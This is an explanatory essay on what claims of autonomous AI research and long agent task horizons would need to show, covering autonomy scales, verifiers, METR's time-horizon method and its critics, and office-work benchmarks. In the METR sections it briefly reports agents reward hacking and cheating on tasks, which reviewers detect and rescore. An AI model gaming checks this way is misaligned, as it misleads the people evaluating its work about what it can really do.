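# Autonomous research and long-horizon work by AI systems: what the claims would need to show

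## What a claim of autonomous original research asserts

Autonomous research by AI systems is scientific or technical work in which a machine makes many of the choices that a researcher would otherwise make, such as what to try, which experiment or calculation to run, and how to read the result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this ambition to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and to Adam, a laboratory robot that King's group built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have since widened the range of work that developers give to machines, which now includes writing research code, planning laboratory experiments, proving theorems, going through law-firm files and building financial models. Sometimes several models divide the job.

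On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what the company works on, which results to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

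The intern is an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) does not count a model as a research agent if a person drives every step, however good its answers are. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do much better or worse in a different scaffold, so a result reflects both. The "few days" in OpenAI's definition is a human baseline, the time or score of skilled people on the same task. OpenAI estimated its task times, and a baseline from people who did the work would be stronger evidence.

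### Four parts that can fail separately

The bolder claim, that a system did original research on its own, means that the result is correct, original and important, and that the system produced it autonomously. Any of these four can be false while the others are true. King includes all four among the nine dimensions on which he would judge an AI scientist, and he wants separate evidence for each because a single score would hide the trade-offs.

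Checking that an output is correct requires a verifier, such as a proof checker, a program test, a measurement, an expert or another model. King accepts an independent experiment, an observation or a formal proof, but considers review by another language model insufficient. Much useful work, such as a legal memo, can't be verified by experiment, observation or proof. Graders instead use a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that experts write for the task, which covers only what those experts thought of.

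A result is original if nobody already knew it, had published it or had supplied it to the system. The usual threat to originality is contamination, which means that the answer, or material that reveals it, was in the model's training data or accessible during the test. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that propose equations to fit a set of data and then refine them. The results look promising, but the standard test equations were in the training data, so a model may have recalled a correct answer. King's remedy is to work on a question that nobody has answered, and to record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. Restricting a system to what people knew before a certain date is a weaker substitute, since hints of later work can leak in.

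Research can be original even if it only combines existing findings. In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by joining two bodies of literature that no publication had connected. King counts this kind of recombination as creative if it changes what people can predict, explain or do.

Autonomy, the share of the work done without human decisions, is probably the easiest part to overstate, because human help leaves few traces in a finished paper. King would determine it from a provenance record of the saved prompts, sources, attempts, outputs and human interventions that show how a result arose. He would also weigh the interventions, counting a decisive idea much more heavily than the replacement of a reagent bottle. A system should lose credit for autonomy when experts quietly repair its reasoning.

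Independent experts should judge whether a result matters, but they often cannot do so early. Ding and colleagues describe two studies by Si and others. In the first, from 2024, blind reviewers rated research ideas from a language-model agent as more novel than ideas from expert researchers. In the follow-up, people carried out ideas of both kinds, and those that had scored high for novelty did not hold up.

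Adam does fairly well on all four parts. It looked for the unidentified genes behind yeast enzymes whose reactions biologists already knew. It formed hypotheses from a store of facts about yeast metabolism, chose growth experiments to test them, ran the experiments with robot arms and measured growth with optical sensors. It identified six genes, a new finding that rested on physical measurement. But the discovery was modest, and Adam could choose only from one family of growth experiments, which its designers had fixed.

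OpenAI's claim is narrower than Adam's record. It covers correctness, though an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and autonomy within limits that people set. OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern" does not require it to find anything new or important, so a system can meet the definition without making discoveries.

### Two scales of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and researchers have adapted the car industry's scale to grade it. The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself on any road. Kramer and colleagues apply this scale to science almost unchanged, keeping levels 0 to 5. Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* starts from the same model but uses levels 0 to 6, based on what people still have to give the machine.

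| Level | Scale from the 2023 survey | Takahashi's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The computer executes a program |
| 1 | Computers assist with one aspect, such as data analysis | The system searches for a solution inside a closed problem, such as the game of Go |
| 2 | A machine handles one important part of discovery, such as predicting protein structures | The system searches where each candidate needs a real experiment |
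| 3 | A machine runs the full cycle of discovery in a restricted domain | The system generates and tests hypotheses in a format that people fixed |
| 4 | A machine runs the full cycle in several domains, with limited ability to set its own goals | The system also searches over the format of its hypotheses, and may propose new things to measure |
| 5 | A machine handles all of science without human intervention | The system plans and carries out research from a purpose that people give it |
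| 6 | (none) | The system sets its own purpose |

Both scales place successors of the laboratory robot Adam at level 3. Kramer and colleagues list Eve, a drug-discovery robot, as one example. Takahashi gives the same level to a later system from King's group, which improves its own model of how yeast responds to nutrients but keeps the model in a format its programmers chose.

The two classifications differ on the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI and its collaborators presented in 2024. The system proposes machine-learning research ideas, edits the experimental code, interprets the results, writes a paper and then reviews it. Takahashi puts it at level 4 within its field, because it states its hypotheses in free natural language and tests them in a closed loop. On the survey's wording, it could reach level 3 at most, because it works in one restricted domain. The survey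 lists "No existing system" under examples for levels 4 and 5.

The disagreement comes from the driving automation scale, which combines how much of the driving the car does with how many kinds of road it can handle. The survey kept that combination, while Takahashi deliberately left out breadth and difficulty. He also qualifies what level 4 means for the AI Scientist, which can form only hypotheses that its language model can turn into program code, a small part of experimental science. Both placements seem defensible, and a reader learns very little from "level 4" without the scale.

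A level also does not measure importance. Takahashi places automated theorem proving at level 1 because the search runs entirely inside the computer, from axioms and rules that people supply. A system that settled a famous conjecture this way might therefore rank below a robot that tunes the growing conditions of a cell culture, because the robot's task needs real experiments and so counts as level 2.

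King, a co-author of the 2023 survey, has since set out his own scale. OpenAI's intern would fit its level 2, where a system joins several research tasks together while people control the programme and intervene repeatedly. Raters have trouble applying any such scale consistently. When Ding and colleagues audited 24 research systems, they had a second rater grade ten of the works again from the abstracts alone. The two raters agreed 90% of the time on which files the developers had released, but 50% of the time on the level of autonomy. They might have agreed more often if the second rater had seen the full papers. Still, a list of who made which decision is safer evidence than a level.

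### When a machine deserves credit

Such a list also matters for credit. King bases credit on intellectual contribution, regardless of who wrote the final paper. He would give a machine substantive credit if there were evidence that it came up with the essential new hypothesis, devised the decisive experiment or proof, and worked out the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it.

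Many celebrated human scientists would fail that test. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to explain energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. Enrico Fermi developed the theory that explained the neutrino's role in the decay, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle in 1956. None of them supplied all three of the hypothesis, the interpretation and the experiment, yet Reines won a Nobel Prize for the detection alone. Charles Darwin supplied the idea of natural selection, much of the evidence and the interpretation. But Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea independently, so biology would have had it without Darwin, though perhaps less well argued.

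The last condition may be even harder for machines to meet, because many groups can apply similar models to the same problem. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture is that, given a string of random bits and a noisy copy of it, no yes-or-no function of the string carries more information about the copy than a single bit of the string does. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) records that three teams posted separate AI-assisted proofs in September 2026, and OpenAI's public mathematics collection contains another proof. If any one of the AI systems involved had been unavailable, somebody would very likely still have proved the conjecture.

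So King's conditions work better as a description of full credit than as a minimum for any credit, and his wording allows that reading. A machine that supplied only the hypothesis would then get the same kind of credit as Pauli. The conditions do require the provenance record in every case. King points out that without it, nobody may be able to tell a machine's discovery from a human discovery that a machine rephrased.

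### Where an argument came from, and who checked it

A provenance record shows where an argument came from, not whether it is right, and Tian and Narayanan insist on keeping the two separate. They classify recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, by who posed the question, how AI contributed to the solution, who checked the reasoning, what supports any computation, and who wrote the explanation, with a separate scale for each. A key lemma supplied by a model is still the model's contribution after the authors check it. If people write the rest of a proof but rely on a machine's lemma that nobody checked, the whole theorem remains unverified.

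How much AI contributes to a proof and how strongly the proof is verified can vary independently. Vincent Tan used AI models to explore proof strategies and refine lemmas for two papers on channels that two senders share, and he stated in each that he had verified every mathematical statement and proof himself. By Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami's own account, AI systems produced one of the Courtade–Kumar proofs and its detailed derivations, while they gave high-level direction and feedback. Yet that proof is more strongly verified than Tan's, because they also provide a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

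Dimitris Papailiopoulos's result on the binary deletion channel came about in a similar way and has much weaker support. This channel drops bits at random without marking the gaps. The result determines the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which messages can get through reliably, to within one hundredth of a bit. Papailiopoulos posed the question and steered the project. Agents developed the arguments, ran numerical checks, reviewed the proofs and drafted the manuscript. He wrote afterwards that he did not fully understand the proof. The published code rigorously certifies the numbers, but they support the result only if a chain of mathematical reasoning connects them to the channel's capacity. Tian and Narayanan infer that no person or proof checker had completely verified that chain, and they call the result provisional.

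In every result Tian and Narayanan classified, people had formulated or selected the question. Judging by this sample, "autonomous" in mathematics describes only the work done after the question is chosen. Tian and Narayanan also decline to split credit into percentages. Time spent, lines of text and originality would each give a different split, and a human's reduction of the problem may have made the machine's lemma possible.

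### Ranking the verifiers

Some checks are much stronger than others. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds by how independent they are of the system being tested and how hard they are for that system to pass without being right.

| Rank | What decides | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof checker | Lean accepts a machine-written proof | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in words |
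| 2 | Running the output against tests | FunSearch, a mathematical search system, runs and scores each program its model proposes | Whether a right number came from a right mechanism |
| 3 | A physical measurement or a simulator | CAMEO, a materials laboratory system, measures a sample to select its next experiment | What the measurement means |
| 4 | Cited sources | A literature agent ties each statement to a paper | Whether the paper supports the conclusion |
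| 5 | An indirect or learned score | A trained model grades each step of an argument | Whether the system learned to satisfy the grader |
| 6 | Human experts | Reviewers rate research ideas blind | Whether the idea works when somebody tries it |
| 7 | Other agents | Agents in a group approve one another's work | Whether they share the same mistake |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | GPT-4 grades the output of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4 | Nearly everything: ChemCrow's developers found that it could not reliably tell correct from flawed results |

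Automatic tests rank above experts because they are harder to game. A persuasive but wrong answer can mislead a person more easily than it can make a failing program run. The ranking does not reflect depth, and an expert may notice that a program passes every test but solves the wrong problem. A rubric's place in the ranking depends on who applies it. It belongs at rank 6 when experts apply it, but when a model does, the grade depends partly on rank 8, however good the criteria are.

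Different parts of one piece of work can also need different ranks. When an astronomy agent chooses where to point a telescope, the follow-up observation physically checks that choice, but nothing may check the agent's reading of the resulting spectrum. In the deletion-channel proof, exact and interval arithmetic checks the numbers, at about rank 2, but the reasoning that connects them to the channel was checked only by agents auditing one another, at rank 7. Tian and Narayanan grade a theorem by its weakest indispensable step.

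## The METR time horizon: measuring agents by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how big a job an AI agent can handle by how long the job would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On tasks with checkable answers, the paper reports horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

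### From timed tasks to a single number

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first times people on its tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

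Most of the tasks come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research problems with an eight-hour budget. METR also wrote very short software tasks for the bottom of the range, which starts at about one second. A program scores every task, and Ding and colleagues rank this kind of verifier second-strongest.

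Next, the agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. METR chooses a scaffold for the model by testing it on a small, separate set of tasks, and limits how long each run may last and how much text the model may process. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task, and rescore those runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in METR's public data for the January 2026 version of the test.

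METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of completing it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how steeply that chance falls with each doubling of task length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. Many tasks are close variants of one another, so METR weights each by one over the square root of the size of its family, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates to get the doubling time.

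The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and set *p* to 0.8. The quantity β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must then equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386, so

$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

The answer depends heavily on β, and the value used here, 0.565, is illustrative. It comes from an older model, GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5, which gives that β. With the same slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 4.9 hours, and would complete about 73% of eight-hour tasks and 42% of forty-hour tasks. If β were 1 instead, its 80% horizon would be about 10 hours.

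In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) warns against treating the 80% figure as a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. If a model gets better at the very long tasks that it completes 20% of the time, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model got no worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, and says METR kept the simple one partly so that readers could follow the method. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimates the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

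The logistic curve also doesn't explain how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming problems and finds it useful for ranking models, but treats the curve as a convenient summary. The resulting horizons depend on who sets the human baseline, which family of tasks is tested and which attempts are available for each model.

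### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, which is used as a measure of the task's difficulty. People often misread it as a claim that an agent can work unattended for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer steps and can often write the code in one go, so an agent might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. Another agent might run for a week without doing anything that would take a person more than an hour.

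A long task, in METR's sense, is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could divide them up.

A model fails, by definition, half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. These failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern throughout METR's data. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected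 if every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

This matters to anyone who hopes to get past a failure by running the agent again, because on many tasks the second run will fail like the first. An average success rate of 50% is little help to a user who cannot tell in advance which tasks those are. Repeat reliability, the chance of succeeding on every one of several attempts, must therefore be measured separately.

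The present test cannot measure horizons at higher success rates. With the illustrative slope from GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about six minutes at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the 50% trend, because the 80% trend does. This argument is weaker if, as Kwa says, the 80% figures are not independent of the 50% figures.

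METR suggests thinking of the person in the comparison as a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Somebody who already knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of that person's work.

### From 170 tasks to the November 2026 update

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The best model tested had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon among available models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised the test. *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them.

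| | March 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, reusing old estimates for the earliest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
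| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The revision made the trend since 2023 steeper by lowering the horizons of old models and raising those of new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so that the two versions measure slightly different things. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also points out that the new version can't independently confirm the old one, because 155 tasks are in both.

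At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the agents, and it tested the effect of that change separately. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old software on the same tasks, apparently because its scaffold suited them. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher in the new software, at 164 minutes compared with 122, but the error bars were wide enough to cover both figures. METR found that the software explained only a small part of the overall changes in the estimates.

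A more serious problem was that the suite had too few tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. The added tasks helped somewhat, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for those were often guesses. By May METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and METR (2026), in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

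METR responded with the November update, which added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimization tasks.

Longer tasks are less likely to have measured human times, though. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the human times in the November update are mostly estimates too. This is understandable, because timing a 30-hour task properly means paying several professionals for most of a week each, and some of them will fail. But if the estimates were off by half, the horizon would be off by about as much, and running the agents more often would not reveal the error.

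Part of the difference between the new doubling time of 3.6 months and the 2025 figure of seven months comes from the starting date, so the comparison doesn't show that progress has doubled in speed. The new figure is about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the period since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for the period since 2024. The long-run average is clearly out of date, but these figures don't show that growth was still speeding up during 2026.

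Cotra's forecasts show how hard this is to judge from the inside. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the two are only loosely comparable because the November figure comes from a harder set of tasks.

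### Judgment tasks

The November update also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR chose them because research on AI requires the same kind of judgment.

In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs by whether METR could use them. They found none of the designs useful. Yet METR graded recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These results seem to conflict, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without anyone at METR wanting to run it. The comparison with people is indirect, since the bar is whatever METR's own researchers would accept from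 a design.

In the second task, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had tested conceptual reasoning before. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026) lists a benchmark called *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* among the tests METR gave that model in September. Philosophy is relevant to an evaluator of coding agents because a researcher has to tell a good argument from a bad one long before an experiment can settle the matter.

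A plausible reason models lag here is that developers improve them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. That works well for code and mathematics but is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in the choice of a new research direction. METR saw a similar weakness in June, when Claude Mythos 5 did well on the hard software tasks but, on an open-ended research task, chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

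Two tasks are a small sample, and human experts are a weaker verifier than automatic tests, though the experts here were hard to persuade. The results are a good reason not to read the 27 hours as a horizon for research in general, but they don't show how large the gap is, because neither task yields a length in hours. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

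### Statistical objections

Even for tasks that a program can score, errors in the human times carry over into the horizon. METR treats each human time as exact. In late November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertainty in the human times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The confidence intervals widened by a modest 14%. Systematic errors matter more. People work at very different speeds, and if METR's timings were off by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 hours to about 62.

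Failed human attempts are another source of error. METR leaves them out of its average, so a task that most people fail can look as short as it was for the one person who finished it. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR believes its times are instead too long, because its contractors lack the background a professional would have. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel.

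The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. This is because an error that makes all human times too long by the same factor raises every point equally on a logarithmic scale, which shifts the line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

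Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from which of 26 models solved each one, with the statistics that examiners use to compare test questions, and then plotted difficulty against human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and take up the same space on METR's graph.

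Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's formula did, on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely of the GPT-4 generation, and the new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so this objection affects the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

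Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score for each model, which does not directly use minutes, and rescaled it to fit METR's axis. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore show ability on this set of tasks very well, even though its axis in minutes and hours is only approximately right. If so, the graph would be more reliable for ranking models than for deciding how long a job to give them.

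In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The suite he examined had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours, so the topics that happen to be common at a given length have a large effect on the results at that length. Reasonable alternative curves mostly gave results within METR's confidence intervals, which he admits are very wide. The choice of analysis still matters more as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

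None of this makes it safe to extrapolate the trend. Moss fitted four different growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential, partly because it fitted the 2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and partly because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. These findings are compatible, since Moss's four curves do not include the ones METR rejected. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than a day may have a flat or unusually steep stretch of their own, which a test that assumes a straight line would not detect.

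### Are the tasks realistic?

The best-known criticism of the measure concerns its tasks. In January 2026, Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that people who share the graph use it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce, and that the tasks are too unrealistic to support this.

METR's own ratings give him some support. It scored its tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors, features it expected to distinguish real work from a test and to affect agents' performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task had 3.2 of the sixteen and no task had more than 8. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. It also found that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

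METR doesn't really dispute that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It replies that the horizon was never a measure of how much work AI can take over, and that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. On this view, a critic can reject the 27 hours as a description of office work and still accept that the horizon is doubling.

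In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin argues that the benchmarks from other domains share the faults of METR's: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are about as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. If every test has the same errors, agreement between the tests proves little. This seems to me the strongest part of his case, and METR cannot answer it with evidence from other benchmarks.

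The time a task takes people can also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between how long people took and whether models succeeded, and it doubted that a time horizon made sense there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When task length is so weakly related to difficulty, a time horizon is close to meaningless, even if the tasks are realistic.

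METR's better evidence comes from studies that kept the work realistic but changed how it was graded. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent worked on real issues from large open-source software projects. METR read every issue first to make sure the agent had what it needed, and noted that no private knowledge was missing because these projects hold their discussions in public. The agent performed substantially worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *Notes* summarize a later study that used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. In that study, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' repairs that passed the tests.

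A rejection rate of that size can shorten a time horizon by far more than half. Suppose maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length. An agent that passed the tests 50% of the time would then produce acceptable work 25% of the time, and an agent would have to pass every time to reach 50%. The 50% horizon for acceptable work would shrink to almost nothing. Real agents would do better because they could revise their work after a maintainer's comments, and METR limits the finding to agents that get no such feedback or further tuning.

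METR's doubling time applies to real work only if the ratio between agents' horizons on clean tasks and on messy ones stays roughly constant. If an agent's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, for example, both double at the same rate. If the gap widens, METR's trend overstates agents' rate of progress as well as their ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that it does overstate both, based on figures OpenAI and Google released about work inside the two companies.

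## Simulated projects and businesses: testing whether agents keep to a plan

A long time horizon is weak evidence of planning, which here means choosing subgoals, remembering commitments, noticing that a plan has failed, and revising it. An agent can finish a 27-hour debugging job by reacting to one error message after another. A shopkeeper has to find a supplier before filling the shelves, remember that an order is due on Thursday and that she owes a customer a refund, notice if the order doesn't come, and buy elsewhere. She can fail at any of these tasks even in a week with only a few hours of work.

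### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

The usual argument against trusting agents with long plans is arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the job, its chance of getting through *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. At 99% per step,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time, and the odds fall below even at step 69.

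The weak point is the assumption that one wrong step ruins the job. Programmers make mistakes all day, run the program, see it crash and fix it. Suppose an agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting harm. Its chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^{n}$$

With *p* still at 99%, an agent that repairs half its errors completes 61% of 100-step jobs, and one that repairs nine in ten completes 90%. Errors still compound, but more slowly. The agent that repairs nine in ten completes 37% of 1,000-step jobs, the same rate that an agent without repair achieves on 100-step jobs.

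Even this version is crude. Repairs take extra steps, and an agent can break something that worked. Errors are also not independent, since an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may carry the mistake through the rest of the work. The value of *r* also depends heavily on the kind of work, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a board presentation, which produces no error message.

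*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on repair. It tested nine models on 32 scenarios, 25 of them in software development, such as building a playable version of the board game Gomoku. Each scenario has one to five tasks, and later tasks build on the agent's earlier results. An agent passes a task if it meets at least 60% of the rubric. If it falls short, another model playing the user tells it which criteria it failed and why.

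| Model | Passed within one round | Passed within two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.4% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro started level, but GPT-5.2 made much better use of the criticism. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so they seem to count whole scenarios. If so, GPT-5.2's gain comes from just eight of them. A bigger limitation is that the simulated user found the errors using the rubric, so the agents only had to fix them, whereas *r* in the formula above requires agents to both find and fix errors.

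AgencyBench also gives an idea of how long such jobs are. Li and colleagues put the average scenario at 90 tool calls and one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Their figures for individual models differ from these averages, ranging from 21 to 105 rounds of tool calls, 1.2 to 4.1 million tokens, and about 20 minutes to 1.4 hours. A round can contain several calls, which may explain part of the difference.

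### AA-Briefcase: several weeks of office work

AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last for weeks. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, describes four such projects with a total of 91 tasks in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months writing them. The agent has to produce financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups from nearly 2,000 source files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict one another, as they would in a real company, and some requirements appear in the files but not in the instructions.

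Graders check each piece of work against a rubric, which can be very concrete. In *AA Briefcase Lite*, the public example, one check requires a market overview to fit on a single page, and an agent fails if it squeezes several pages of content onto an oversized sheet. Graders also compare each piece of work with another model's version, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.

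The three kinds of grade feed into one Elo rating, the system that chess uses to rank players by their results against one another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version, had these leaders in early December 2026:

| Model | Elo | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | −9 / +10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 | −10 / +11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 | −11 / +11 |
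| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1729 | −10 / +10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1697 | −11 / +11 |

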